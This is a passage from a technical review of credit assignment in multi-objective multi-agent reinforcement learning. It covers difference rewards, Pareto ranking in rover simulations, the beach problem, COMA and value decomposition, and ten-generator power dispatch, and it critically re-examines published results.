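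Two details weaken the comparison of scalarisations. The experiment compared a product with no weights to a weighted sum whose weights changed throughout training. The product's success is also inconsistent with the published formulas. If a pushing robot scores 0 on effort, its product is 0 however much its push helps, so it has no reason to push. The teams did deliver the load, so the experiment must have scaled the scores in a way the paper does not describe. Neither detail affects the advantage of D over G within the weighted sum.

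Agents with global rewards were also sensitive to the learning algorithm's settings, unlike agents with difference rewards. Yliniemi and Tumer add that teams with difference rewards coped with noisy sensors, failing robots and outside forces, but give no numbers for this.

### Rovers, and why ranking has to come last

A designer who has no weights in mind can look for the whole Pareto front instead. NSGA-II is a popular genetic algorithm for this. It keeps a population of candidate policies, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. It ranks candidates by dominance. Those that no other candidate dominates come first, those that only the first group dominates come second, and so on. Within a rank, it selects candidates in sparser regions first, measuring sparsity by the gap between a candidate's neighbours.

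Yliniemi and colleagues based their finding that differencing has to come before ranking on a simulation of ten rovers and 50 points of interest. Each point holds one of two types of data, and collecting each type is an objective. They ran NSGA-II 100 times with differencing before ranking, 100 times with differencing after ranking, and 100 times with the global scores alone. Teams performed moderately well with the global scores alone, but the median run with differencing first dominated the best of those runs.

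An invented example shows why ranking first fails. Three teams in the population score (40, 20), (30, 30) and (20, 40), and none dominates another. A fourth team scores (25, 25) with a certain rover and (24, 23) without it.

| Fourth team | Scores | Teams that dominate it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rover | (25, 25) | (30, 30) | 2 |
| Without the rover | (24, 23) | (30, 30) | 2 |

The rover improves both objectives, with differences of +1 and +2. But the team's rank is 2 with or without its contribution, so the difference in rank is 0. The team would have to gain more than 5 on one objective to reach the first rank, and a single rover usually can't add that much. The second stage of the sorting doesn't help, because it uses the gap between a candidate's neighbours, which stays the same when the candidate moves between them. Yliniemi and colleagues describe the result as a series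 of perfectly flat plateaus. Most rovers get zero feedback, including those that help the team on both objectives.

Ranking causes problems even without difference rewards. Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems*, point out that when rewards are rare, a team idle near one target can score the same as a team close to discovering several. NSGA-II cannot distinguish them. They added a bonus for varied movement to every objective, and hypervolume rose by an average of 18% in one two-objective rover task and 48% in another. The bonus went to whole teams, so it doesn't show which rover earned it.

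Less precise credit sometimes works better. Thakar and colleagues credited each rover's policy with its own contribution to the hypervolume and compared this with a cruder version, in which every policy received the hypervolume of the whole set its team belonged to. Both clearly outperformed standard NSGA-II. On a map dense with rewards, the cruder version learned much faster and reached a considerably larger hypervolume. On a larger map with fewer rewards, the precise version was slightly better. Thakar and colleagues suggest that one rover's contribution on the dense map may have been too small for its policy to learn from quickly.

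Each method had only five runs, so the small advantage on the hard map is weak evidence. The cruder version's lead over NSGA-II is more informative because this version gives all ten rovers in a team the same credit, so the lead cannot come from telling good rovers from bad ones. Both new versions also build each new team by picking every rover's policy separately from the whole population, whereas NSGA-II combines two parent teams. This difference may account for much of the gain. In later experiments with rare rewards, Thakar reports improvements of up to 20% with the precise version.

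### A beach with a known Pareto front

In all of these problems, the experimenters could only compare methods with each other. Mannion and colleagues wanted an absolute standard, so they designed a problem small enough that they could list every possible arrangement and work out the true Pareto front.

Their beach has five sections in a row. It uses the same two formulas as the bars, with an ideal attendance of three for 50 tourists or five for 100, and again 70% of the tourists are of one type. Half of all the tourists start in the second section and half in the fourth. Each tourist chooses once whether to move one section left, move one section right or stay, and then receives a reward. Tourists from both starting points can reach only the middle section, so any single large crowd must form there.

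Each tourist learned with its own table of estimated rewards, and the two objectives always had equal weights. Mannion and colleagues ran each method 50 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. They counted the Pareto-optimal outcomes that appeared in any run at any time, and measured the hypervolume of the best outcomes in each run, averaged over the runs. The results table gives this average as a share of the true front's hypervolume. It also includes two versions of G with a shaping bonus, called Middle and Spread.

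| Reward | Optimal outcomes found, 50 tourists | Hypervolume, 50 tourists | Optimal outcomes found, 100 tourists | Hypervolume, 100 tourists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, D | 12 of 12 | 99.7% | 16 of 19 | 99.3% |
| Global + Middle | 10 of 12 | 92.2% | 0 of 19 | 85.2% |
| Global + Spread | 1 of 12 | 73.5% | 0 of 19 | 58.8% |
| Global, G | 0 of 12 | 72.1% | 0 of 19 | 64.5% |
| Random moves | 0 of 12 | 69.5% | 0 of 19 | 48.1% |
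| Local, L | 0 of 12 | 60.0% | 0 of 19 | 57.9% |

With 50 tourists, local rewards did worse than no learning. One likely reason is that the local capacity score pushes tourists towards an even spread of ten per section, which gives a total capacity score of 1.8. Random moves send a third of each group to the middle, which leaves the other four sections emptier and gives an average total of about 2.3. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with 100 tourists local rewards covered more hypervolume than random moves, even though random moves again had a better capacity score than an even spread.

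Agents rewarded with G never produced a Pareto-optimal outcome in 500,000 rounds at each size, and with 50 tourists they barely did better than chance. This result is harder to reconcile with a simple reading of the theory, because G measures exactly what the designer cares about and the arrangement with the highest G is an equilibrium for agents that receive it. In the original bar problem, which has a single objective, Wolpert and colleagues' agents did eventually reach the best arrangement with G.

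More training might not have helped. Felten and colleagues repeated both beach experiments with local and global rewards and also found that global rewards worked better. The tourists' average reward was higher early on, while they were still exploring, and then fell. The agents found good arrangements but could not keep them. Mannion and colleagues attribute this to the shared reward, which does not distinguish one tourist's helpful move from another's harmful one. As exploration fades, the agents settle into whatever behaviour they have learned from that reward.

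By contrast, agents with the difference reward performed better as exploration fell. Early in training they had already learned to crowd the middle and leave a few tourists of each type elsewhere, but random moves kept disturbing the arrangement.

### Good and bad hints

The Middle heuristic gives the middle section a potential of 1 and the others 0. This is partly right, because the crowd has to go to the middle, but it doesn't specify how many tourists of each type should stay away. The Spread heuristic assigns an equal share of the tourists to each section, which is close to the worst arrangement for capacity.

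Middle helped a great deal. In the early rounds its hypervolume was even higher than that of the difference reward, because the hint produced the crowd while random exploration sent a few tourists elsewhere. The advantage shrank as exploration fell. With 100 tourists, Middle still had a much higher hypervolume than plain G but found no optimal outcome. Spread made little difference with 50 tourists and made results worse with 100.

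Mannion and colleagues present these results as support for the theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the Pareto front unchanged, but the experiment does not quite fit the theorem, which requires a final potential of zero. The task ends after one move, and both starting sections have a potential of zero under Middle, so with a final potential of zero the heuristic would have added nothing to any reward. Since it did change the results, the tourists must have received a bonus for ending up in the middle. With the experiment's discount factor, that bonus was worth 0.9, whereas one tourist's move can change the combined global reward by no more than about 0.25. The results show that a well-chosen bonus can help agents find the front, but they are not evidence that the theorem's guarantee holds in practice.

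### What the weights called for

In the beach problem with 50 tourists, a designer who weights the two objectives equally wants the third of the 12 optimal outcomes, or the fifth if the designer normalises the differences by their own range.

A team that followed the weighting perfectly would go straight to that outcome and stay there. It would find only one of the 12 optimal outcomes and cover 94% of the hypervolume, so it would score lower on both measures than the team with difference rewards. Finding all 12 at a single weighting means that the agents, across many runs and with some random moves, passed through outcomes that the weighting did not call for, but it does not show that they settled on the one it did call for.

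One of the paper's graphs comes closer to showing which compromise the agents reached. It tracks the equally weighted global reward during learning, and difference rewards gave the best curve. Mannion and colleagues compare the curves with a ceiling of 1.0, which would require the best possible score on both objectives at once and which they note is out of reach. Their list of optimal outcomes gives best attainable values of 0.958 with 50 tourists and 0.980 with 100. Even comparing the curves with these values would not identify the compromise, because the first and fifth outcomes both score 0.957 but divide the total differently between capacity and mixture.

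The beach is also a poor test of whether agents respond to the weights, because its front has a sharp corner. With 50 tourists, linear weights select these outcomes:

| Weight on capacity | Best outcome (capacity, mixture) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | (4.107, 0.452) |
| 0.45 to 0.53 | Three outcomes between the rows above and below |
| 0.53 to 0.85 | (4.218, 0.441) |
| Above 0.85 | (4.415, 0.325) |

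A designer who raised the weight on capacity from 0.1 to 0.8 should see each objective change by less than 3%, so it would be hard to tell whether agents were following the weights or ignoring them. The bar problem is similar. If each objective is divided by its highest possible score, the same arrangement, with four agents at each of six bars, is best for every weight on capacity from about 0.05 to 0.7. Yliniemi and Tumer tried the full range of weights on this problem but reported only the equal weighting, because exploration around it already produced a spread of good outcomes.

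The other experiments could not check an outcome against its weights either. The robots' weights changed at every step, so there was no single intended trade-off, and the rover experiments used no weights. Such a check requires both scalarising the objectives and searching for the front, but Dixit and Tumer observe in *Pareto-Guided Exploration for Multi-Objective Multiagent Learning* that research on cooperative teams usually treats these two approaches separately.

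Felten and colleagues did vary the weights in a different small problem, and the effect was large. In it, 4,200 simulated drivers each choose among three routes, with two objectives: a short journey and a low toll. The road network contains a shortcut that is tempting for each driver but slows everyone down if all of them take it. When the drivers gave all their weight to travel time, they all took the shortcut and had the longest journeys, averaging 18 units of time. When they gave at least half the weight to the toll, they avoided the shortcut and the average fell to 15, the best possible.

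This happens because the toll charges each driver for the delay they cause everyone else. A driver's own travel time is a local reward. Adding the toll with equal weight turns it into the driver's effect on total travel time, which is a difference reward. Changing the weights in this problem therefore changed both the preference between time and money and how much each driver's reward accounted for the delay they caused others.

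## Neural-network agents that learn their own credit

Most systems, unlike the bar and beach problems, have no short formula for the global reward, or have too many states for an agent to keep a table of estimated rewards. For these systems, researchers use neural networks to choose actions and to estimate each agent's credit from experience. How well an agent's reward matches the designer's goal then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

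### A central critic with a counterfactual baseline

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a method for teams that share one global reward. An actor network chooses an agent's actions, and a critic network estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total discounted reward the team can expect if the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies. The critic takes the whole state and every agent's action as input, but the agents need it only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

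COMA's credit for an agent is the value of the joint action minus the average value over the actions the agent might have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, Q(s, b, a_{-i}).$$

Here $\pi_i(b)$ is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to action $b$. This credit is the aristocrat utility with $Q$ in place of $G$, so nobody has to choose a default action. In the three-plant example, a plant's credit for running high is +1.25 if it runs high half the time and +0.25 if it does so 90% of the time. An agent's credit for its usual action shrinks as it chooses that action more often, and Foerster and colleagues say this is why training is stable.

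The subtracted average is called a baseline. Like the $h$ in a difference utility, it can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. Each update moves the policy along $\nabla \log \pi_i$, the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the credit. On average, a baseline $h$ contributes

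$$\sum_{b} \pi_i(b)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(b)\, h = h\, \nabla \sum_{b} \pi_i(b) = h\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

so it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. This also removes an old difficulty with the aristocrat utility, which depends on the policy that the agent is using it to learn. Earlier researchers mostly avoided that circularity by using fixed defaults.

In the battery example, COMA also correctly gives less credit for draining the battery than for leaving it alone, because $Q$ includes all later rewards and the counterfactual replaces only the present action.

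Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. The game cannot be reset to an earlier moment and replayed with one action changed, so they could not compute exact difference rewards. This table gives the average percentage of battles won after training.

| Team | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Central critic, same credit for all | COMA | Hand-written rule |
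|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The middle two columns differ only in the baseline, so the counterfactual itself added 4 to 10 percentage points. Moving from independent learners to a central critic added 8 to 27 points, which was more than the counterfactual added for three of the four teams. With the mixed team, COMA did worse than a simple rule in which units advance and attack one enemy at a time.

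The StarCraft reward also contains a trade-off between attacking and self-protection. Besides bonuses for kills and victories, the team receives the damage it inflicts minus half the damage it takes. The designer fixes this weighting before COMA computes credit. The paper reports only win rates, so it does not show what balance the teams reached.

COMA assumes that training happens in a simulator or laboratory where the critic can observe everything, and that the critic is accurate even for actions the agents rarely take. Foerster and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, the method converges to a local maximum of the team's return. Because this maximum is only local, COMA can settle in a poor equilibrium, such as the one where neither plant connects to the carbon-capture unit.

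### Splitting the team's value

Instead of subtracting a counterfactual, a designer can train networks to split the team's value into one value per agent. VDN (value-decomposition networks), introduced in 2017, assumes that the team's value is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{team}}(s, a) = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. Training adjusts the individual values until their sum predicts the global reward. QMIX, which followed in 2018, replaces the sum with a network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Both methods ensure that the team's value is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest value. Le and Ta note that this requirement limits which problems the methods can represent, and that the limit can hinder learning.

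The three power plants fit VDN's assumption exactly. If each plant is assigned −4 for running low and −1.5 for running high, the values add up to the global reward in every row of the table, from −12 to −4.5. VDN could learn these values from the global reward alone, including the burden on the reserve that local rewards leave out.

Neither method suits the carbon-capture unit, because the right ranking of one plant's actions depends on what the other plant does. VDN would in effect average over the choices the other plant made during training, so the outcome would again depend on how much the agents explored.

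### Learning the reward function

Dr.Reinforce, the method in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, applies the difference to the immediate reward instead of to $Q$. If the reward function is known, the agents use it directly. If not, the variant Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict the reward from the state and joint action, then uses its predictions to compute the counterfactuals. This is ordinary regression, since the true reward for each recorded action is available as the target. Learning $Q$ is harder because the critic's targets include its own estimates of later rewards and change as the policies change.

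The researchers compared the methods on two tasks with three and eight agents, running each ten times. In a task where rovers spread out over landmarks, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned well with three rovers but struggled with eight, while Dr.Reinforce, which used the true reward function, still did well. The researchers suspect that Dr.ReinforceR's reward network had memorised its training examples and predicted poorly elsewhere. In a task where predators chase prey, Dr.ReinforceR came close to Dr.Reinforce, while COMA struggled with more agents.

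Dr.Reinforce's formulas handle delayed effects poorly. The method adds up an agent's difference rewards over the rest of the episode, each of which is the reward minus its average over the actions the agent's policy might choose. Each later difference reward therefore averages zero, whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose a plant can pay 1 in the morning to charge a battery that saves 5 in the evening. The evening's difference rewards average zero whether the battery is full or empty, so on average the morning choice is credited only with its cost of 1, and the plant learns not to charge. The paper states that the subtraction does not bias learning, but this is true only if an agent's action does not affect the averages subtracted later. The problem may not appear in tasks where the best immediate action is usually also the best in the long run.

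### Several objectives

All of these methods start from a single global reward. MO-MIX, published in 2023, extends value decomposition to several objectives. Its network takes the designer's weights on the objectives as an input, so one trained network can be used for every weighting.

MOMAland, a collection of test problems by Felten and colleagues, makes such methods easier to compare. Each problem returns a vector of rewards. Users can apply weights to this vector and then train the agents with any ordinary multi-agent method. Depending on the problem, the agents receive individual rewards, team rewards or a choice of the two, but the standard settings do not include a difference reward. In one problem, a row of pistons moves a ball to a wall. One objective gives a global reward for the ball's progress, and another gives a local reward to the pistons under the ball. Changing the weights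 in this problem therefore also changes how the agents share credit, as it does with the road toll.

Felten and colleagues also provide a basic method, MOMAPPO, which rescales the objectives, combines them using a set of weights, trains a team on the shared result and repeats this for other weights. They used it with 20 evenly spaced weightings on a task where walking robots carry a package and the objectives are speed and keeping the package steady. In the run with the largest hypervolume, only four of the 20 teams were non-dominated. For each of the other 16, some team trained with different weights did at least as well on both objectives, and therefore at least as well under the weights used to train the dominated team.

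The weights had a more visible effect in a task where simulated drones surround a target. The drones have to stay close to the target and far from one another, and the weights affected how tight a formation they settled into.

### Credit with one entry per objective

Xia and Herrmann keep each agent's credit as a vector and let each agent learn its own weights for combining the entries. The designer's weights for the team stay fixed. The simpler version of their method, MIRL-S, works as follows:

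1. The designer sets the team's weights, and each agent's own weights start at about the same values.
2. The agents act for a while under their current policies, and the system records what happens.
3. A central critic learns from this record to predict the team's future reward on each objective separately. No weights enter at this stage.
4. For each action an agent took, the system draws eight alternative actions from the agent's current policy and holds the other agents' actions fixed. It subtracts the critic's average prediction for the alternatives from its prediction for the real action. The result is a credit vector with one entry per objective.
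5. The agent's own weights turn this vector into a single number, which the system uses to update the policy.
6. The agents act again under the updated policies, and the system computes new credit vectors.
7. This time the team's weights combine the entries. The system works out how a small change in each agent's own weights would have altered the update in step 5, and whether that would have improved the result by the team's weights. It then adjusts the agent's weights accordingly and returns to step 2.

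In the version of the power plant example with a cheap, dirty reserve, switching from low to high adds 1 to the system's cost and removes 4 from its emissions. A plant that is equally likely to run low or high would receive a credit vector of (−0.5, +2) for running high, with cost first. With the team's equal weights, this vector gives +0.75. If the plant's own weight on cost had drifted to 0.9, it would give −0.25 and the plant would learn to run low. Step 7 is meant to correct this drift. On the second record, the team's weights would still favour running high, so the plant's weight on cost should fall.

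An agent may have little reason to use weights other than the team's. If the critic is accurate, combining the credit vector with the team's weights already gives the direction that most quickly improves the team's weighted total. Different weights could help agents leave a poor equilibrium, as a very high weight on emissions can with the carbon-capture unit. But step 7 covers only one update ahead, so it might miss an escape whose benefits come much later.

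In a second version, MIRL-D, a small network sets an agent's weights at every step based on what the agent has observed so far. The agent can then put more weight on saving energy at one moment and on the task at another. The agent's policy also receives these weights as an input.

### How much comes from credit and how much from learned weights

Xia and Herrmann tested the methods on four tasks in which two or three agents move on a plane with two objectives, doing the task and saving energy. In Spread, for example, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. For every method except MO-MIX, they trained a separate team for each of 21 weightings of the objectives and divided 5 million steps equally among the teams, so each team had about 9,500 short episodes.

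Three of the comparison methods use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update. In independent PPO, each agent learns from its own observations. The other two methods add a central critic, which evaluates the state alone in one method and the state together with the joint action in the other. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the hypervolume over three runs.

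| Task | Independent PPO | Central critic, state only | Central critic, state and actions | Objective-wise credit, team's weights | Objective-wise credit, learned weights (MIRL-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1223 ± 15 | 1434 ± 52 | 1512 ± 19 | 1570 ± 9 | 1595 ± 20 |
| Formation | 1360 ± 10 | 1815 ± 40 | 1975 ± 40 | 2179 ± 23 | 2196 ± 16 |
| Line | 1245 ± 70 | 1697 ± 14 | 1697 ± 9 | 1959 ± 26 | 1966 ± 24 |
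| Reference | 1844 ± 24 | 2082 ± 28 | 2413 ± 37 | 2567 ± 22 | 2587 ± 28 |

On Spread, hypervolume rises by 372 from the first method to the last. A central critic accounts for 290 of this, counterfactual credit for 58 and learned weights for 24. With three runs per method, the gain of 24 is about 1.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Learned weights did better on all four tasks, which suggests a real but small benefit, between 0.4% and 1.6%. The simpler MIRL-S reached 1581 on Spread and did no better than fixed weights on Line.

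The gain of 58 is 4.7 times its standard error, and the corresponding gains on the other tasks are larger. Chance is unlikely to explain these gains, but they may not come from counterfactual credit alone, because the methods that use it also have a higher learning rate than PPO and a different kind of network and update rule. The comparison between fixed and learned weights is less affected by such differences, because those methods share the same base program.

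Keeping the credit as a vector probably explains little of the gain either. A weighted sum comes out the same whether the weights are applied before or after subtracting, so the version with the team's weights should behave much like ordinary COMA trained on the weighted total, apart from differences in how well the critic learns. Xia and Herrmann did not include that single-number version in their comparison. Learning individual weights does require the vector, but those weights brought the smallest gain.

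MO-MIX scored 1213 on Spread, slightly below independent PPO, with a standard deviation of 131. Its outcomes clustered in a small part of the range of compromises. Xia and Herrmann point out that a single network had to learn every weighting, and that they had to replace free movement with five options because MO-MIX can choose only from a short list of actions. The result is therefore weak evidence against value decomposition in general.

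None of these scores measures whether a team's behaviour matches the weights it was trained with. Besides hypervolume, Xia and Herrmann report expected utility, the average weighted score over many weightings. But for each weighting, this measure uses whichever team scores best, even if that team trained with different weights. Because the experiment trained a team for each of 21 weightings, one could test the match directly by comparing each team with the other 20 at its own weights. If another team scored higher, the first team did not reach the best compromise available.

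On Spread, with the task's team weight at 0.35, the agents' own learned weights moved apart during training, and under MIRL-D they also changed within an episode. Xia and Herrmann caution that their tasks do not separate the agents' roles clearly enough to connect these changes to particular behaviour.

### Independent training and local rewards

In the first column of the table, "independent" means that the agents train without a shared critic. Such agents can receive any reward, so the column can't be read as the score for local rewards. Foerster and colleagues' independent learners all received the global reward. Xia and Herrmann define their problem with a shared team reward but do not specify whether the independent agents received that reward or their own part of it.

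Le and Ta varied the two choices separately in a foraging game where agents collect food on a grid and some food takes several agents to lift. The table shows average scores over six versions of the game, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Training | Local reward | Global reward | Dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| PPO with a central critic | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

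A central critic helped agents with the global reward but not those with local rewards. The averages also combine versions with very different results. In three versions, the agents that lift a piece of food share its reward according to their contributions, and local rewards did better than global ones. In the other three, only the strongest agent receives the reward, although lifting takes at least two agents. Agents with local rewards failed to learn in two of those three versions, whichever learning algorithm they used. How the designer splits the reward among the agents therefore matters at least as much as whether it is local or global.

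### Dependence graphs

The last column of that table is Le and Ta's own method, which ignores another agent's local rewards until an action could have affected them. It uses a dependence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can affect the second's next state. Following the arrows gives $T_{ji}$, the number of steps before an action by agent $j$ can reach agent $i$, which is infinite if it never can. The action cannot affect the rewards agent $i$ receives before $T_{ji}$ steps have passed, so on average those rewards contribute nothing to the update, just like a baseline.

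They do contribute noise, and Le and Ta bound how much. With global rewards and $N$ agents, their bound on the average squared size of an update from one run is proportional to $N^2$. With the graph, it is roughly proportional to the sum of $\gamma^{T_{ji}}$ over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. For ten agents that never affect one another, this sum is 10, compared with $N^2 = 100$. If every agent takes 50 steps to affect each of the others, the sum is about 64 with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and about 10.5 with a factor of 0.9. Long delays therefore lower the bound much less when the discount factor is close to 1.

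Le and Ta tested the effect of team size in a version of Spread with a known graph. Global rewards worked well in small teams and poorly in large ones, while local rewards held up better as teams grew. The graph method did well at every team size. But Le and Ta had added random noise to every agent's reward. A global reward sums this noise, so the test favours methods that leave out other agents' rewards.

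In most systems the designer has to estimate the graph. Le and Ta train one network to predict agent $j$'s action from $j$'s situation, and another to predict it from the same information plus agent $i$'s situation before and after the action. If the second network's predictions are clearly more confident, the action has had a detectable effect on agent $i$, and the method draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$. In the foraging game, graphs learned this way worked almost as well as one that simply linked nearby agents.

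The method brought no overall improvement on SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, where QMIX did consistently well. Le and Ta assume that an agent can tell from its own observations which others may affect it, which they acknowledge is hard to guarantee. An agent just out of sight can walk into view a moment later. Their procedure also detects only traces of other agents' actions, so it can miss the effects of their positions.

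The experiments have one objective each, but a missing arrow in the learned graph could also distort a trade-off between several objectives. In the original power plant example, the cost and emissions of the expensive reserve could be treated as the reward of a fourth agent. If the learned graph had no arrows from the plants to the reserve, the plants would receive almost no credit for reducing its use. They would learn to run at low output, as they did with purely local rewards, and emissions would again worsen far more than cost.

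## Simulated power plants: fuel cost against emissions

Dispatch means deciding how much each generator should produce each hour to meet demand. *Multi-Objective Dynamic Dispatch Optimisation using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Mason and colleagues, 2016) applied learning agents to a standard version of this task, with fuel cost and emissions as the conflicting objectives. Two longer papers on the same simulated plant followed in 2017 and 2018. The plant works like the three-plant example but has ten generators and realistic cost curves, and its true Pareto front is unknown.

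### Ten generators and one day

The simulation covers 24 hours and uses generator data that M. Basu published in 2008. A generator that produces $P$ megawatts for an hour has

$$\text{cost} = a + bP + cP^2 + |d \sin(e(P^{\min} - P))|, \qquad \text{emissions} = k_0 + k_1P + k_2P^2 + k_3 \exp(k_4P).$$

The constants differ between generators. The sine term adds the ripples in the cost curve that occur when steam valves open. The emissions are sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide, measured in pounds.

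Every hour, total output must equal demand plus the power lost in transmission. Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output, and a ramp limit on how much its output can change from one hour to the next. Nine agents each control one generator, and a tenth generator, the slack generator, supplies the rest of the required output. The simulation blocks any choice that would take an agent's generator past its limits. It doesn't restrict the slack generator in this way, so the third objective is a penalty for exceeding that generator's limits.

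An agent observes only the change in demand since the previous hour and its own generator's previous output. It doesn't observe the level of demand or the other generators' output. It picks one of 101 output levels and learns with a table of estimated values. Mannion and colleagues first tried steps of one megawatt, but some agents then had several times as many actions to explore as others, and the results were often poor.

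The weights are 0.225 on cost, 0.275 on emissions and 0.5 on the penalty. The formulas multiply emissions by 10 to match the scale of cost, so with these weights a pound of emissions counts as much as $12.20 of fuel. In the 2016 paper, each violation adds a million to the penalty. One violation then outweighs about eight hours of fuel and emissions for the best agents, so the penalty matters more than its weight of 0.5 suggests.

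The researchers chose the weights by trying several and looking for "a good balance between the objectives". Because the weights do not record a preference held beforehand, it is harder to judge whether the agents' trade-offs matched one.

The local reward $L$ leaves out the penalty, while the global reward $G$ includes all three objectives. For the difference reward $D$, the default is that the agent's generator keeps its output from the previous hour.

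They also tested $G$ with four kinds of shaping. The High and Low hints were meant to encourage high and low output, and Mixed gave the Low hint to four agents and the High hint to five. The fourth was the counterfactual potential that Devlin and colleagues proposed.

### Results

Each method had 50 runs of 20,000 simulated days. The table combines the weighted-sum results of the 2016 and 2018 papers. The last two rows show NSGA-II and particle swarm optimisation, conventional optimisers that search directly for a whole day's schedule. In particle swarm optimisation, candidate schedules move towards the best ones found so far.

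| Method | Cost ($ million per day) | Emissions (thousand lb per day) | Cost compared with D | Emissions compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, L | 4.11 | 2,883 | 1.5 times | 8.7 times |
| Global + Low | 2.92 | 453 | +9.6% | +36% |
| Global + counterfactual potential | 2.88 | 748 | +8.0% | 2.2 times |
| Global + Mixed | 2.77 | 375 | +4.1% | +13% |
| Global, G | 2.76 | 391 | +3.8% | +18% |
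| Global + High | 2.72 | 368 | +2.0% | +11% |
| Difference, D | 2.66 | 333 | | |
| Particle swarm | 2.55 | 295 | −4.4% | −11% |
| NSGA-II | 2.52 | 310 | −5.3% | −6.8% |

Difference rewards ($D$) gave the best average of any learning method on both objectives, and their lead over $G$ can't plausibly be due to chance. The High hint closed almost half of the gap between $G$ and $D$ in cost and about two fifths in emissions. The hint needs much less information than $D$, which requires every generator's output and the exact formula for $G$.

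Agents using the counterfactual potential learned faster at first than agents using $G$ alone, but their final result was worse, with almost twice the emissions. This happened even though the potential is guaranteed to keep the equilibria of $G$.

Both papers state that NSGA-II's costs are 4.2% lower than those of $D$, but the figures in their tables give 5.3%. The 6.8% they state for emissions is correct.

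The comparison favours the optimisers because the agents explored 5% of the time, so the nine agents together made about 11 random choices in each simulated day. One schedule that Mannion and colleagues print for $D$ emits 317,000 pounds, 5% below the average for $D$, but both optimisers still beat it on both objectives.

Weighting the published average costs and emissions gives a rough comparison, which leaves out the penalty because the tables do not report it. The particle swarm's schedules have the lowest weighted total. The total is 9% higher for $D$, 23% higher for $G$, and more than six times as high for $L$. $L$ and $G$ have worse averages than $D$ on both objectives, so no choice of weights would make them preferable to $D$.

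### Why emissions suffered most

Although the weights favour emissions slightly over cost, poor credit assignment worsened emissions far more than cost. At the designers' rate of $12.20 a pound, the extra emissions are worth about seven times the extra fuel cost under $G$ and more than 20 times under $L$.

As in the three-plant example, agents with local rewards leave the reserve to generate the power. Here the reserve is the slack generator, and without the penalty, nothing discourages them from pushing it far beyond its maximum output. Its fuel cost grows roughly with the square of its output, but its emissions include an exponential term. If that term doubled with every 50 megawatts, an extra 500 megawatts would multiply it by about 1,000.

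Under $G$ the agents receive the slack generator's costs, emissions and penalty, so the same explanation cannot apply. The 18% probably arises because agents that learn from a noisy reward coordinate less well, which makes the slack generator's output fluctuate more. Fluctuation raises average cost and emissions when they increase faster at higher output. For example, if the slack generator alternates between 300 and 500 megawatts instead of running steadily at 400, a cost that grows with the square of output rises by 6% on average, and an emissions term that doubles every 50 megawatts more than doubles.

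Even under $D$, the slack generator absorbs large swings. In the printed schedule, its output falls by 125 megawatts in one hour late in the evening, while no other generator changes by more than 77 megawatts in any hour. That fall would break a ramp limit like those of the other large generators. The results tables give only cost and emissions, so they don't show how often the agents met the objective with the largest weight.

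### When a generator fails

In a second experiment, one of the nine controlled generators, chosen at random, failed after 10,000 days, and the remaining agents had to meet the same demand. Mannion and colleagues found that agents with difference rewards settled into a new stable arrangement much faster than the others. The High and Mixed hints helped agents with $G$ adapt faster and reach better results. Agents with local rewards again did badly.

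This agrees with the bar problem, where agents with difference rewards adapted when 20 others turned selfish. But the learning curves for the failure test show only fuel cost, the objective on which the rewards differed least in the main experiment. A method could therefore appear to have recovered while its emissions stayed high.

### Sum or product

The 2016 paper also tested each reward with product scalarisation.

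| Reward | Cost, sum | Cost, product | Emissions, sum | Emissions, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, L | 4.11 | 4.11 | 2,883 | 1,766 |
| Global + counterfactual potential | 2.88 | 2.89 | 748 | 964 |
| Global, G | 2.76 | 2.76 | 391 | 398 |
| Difference, D | 2.66 | 2.67 | 333 | 390 |

The choice made little difference to cost under any reward. For $G$ and the counterfactual potential, Mannion and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either objective. For $D$, the product raised emissions by a statistically significant 17%.

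In this plant, switching from the sum of the objectives to their product removed nearly all of the emissions advantage of difference rewards. Agents with $G$ emitted 18% more than agents with $D$ under the sum, but only 2% more under the product. Their costs were 3% higher in both cases.

The product of differences also did badly in the bar problem. A further problem here is that the penalty is zero in any hour without violations, so the product is zero however much fuel the plant burns. Agents rewarded with $G$ nevertheless reached the same costs with the product as with the sum. Either the program treated the zero differently from the formula, or avoiding violations was enough to bring costs down.

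### A default that depends on the agent's last action

The order-preservation theorem requires a counterfactual that the agent cannot influence. Holding output at the previous hour's level seems a reasonable default within a single hour, because that level is already fixed. Over a whole day, however, the agent influences this counterfactual because it chose the previous hour's output.

Take the generator's own fuel cost. If it costs $c(P_t)$ to produce $P_t$ in hour $t$, the difference reward for this part is $c(P_{t-1}) - c(P_t)$, the saving compared with the hour before. Over a long run, the discounted total is

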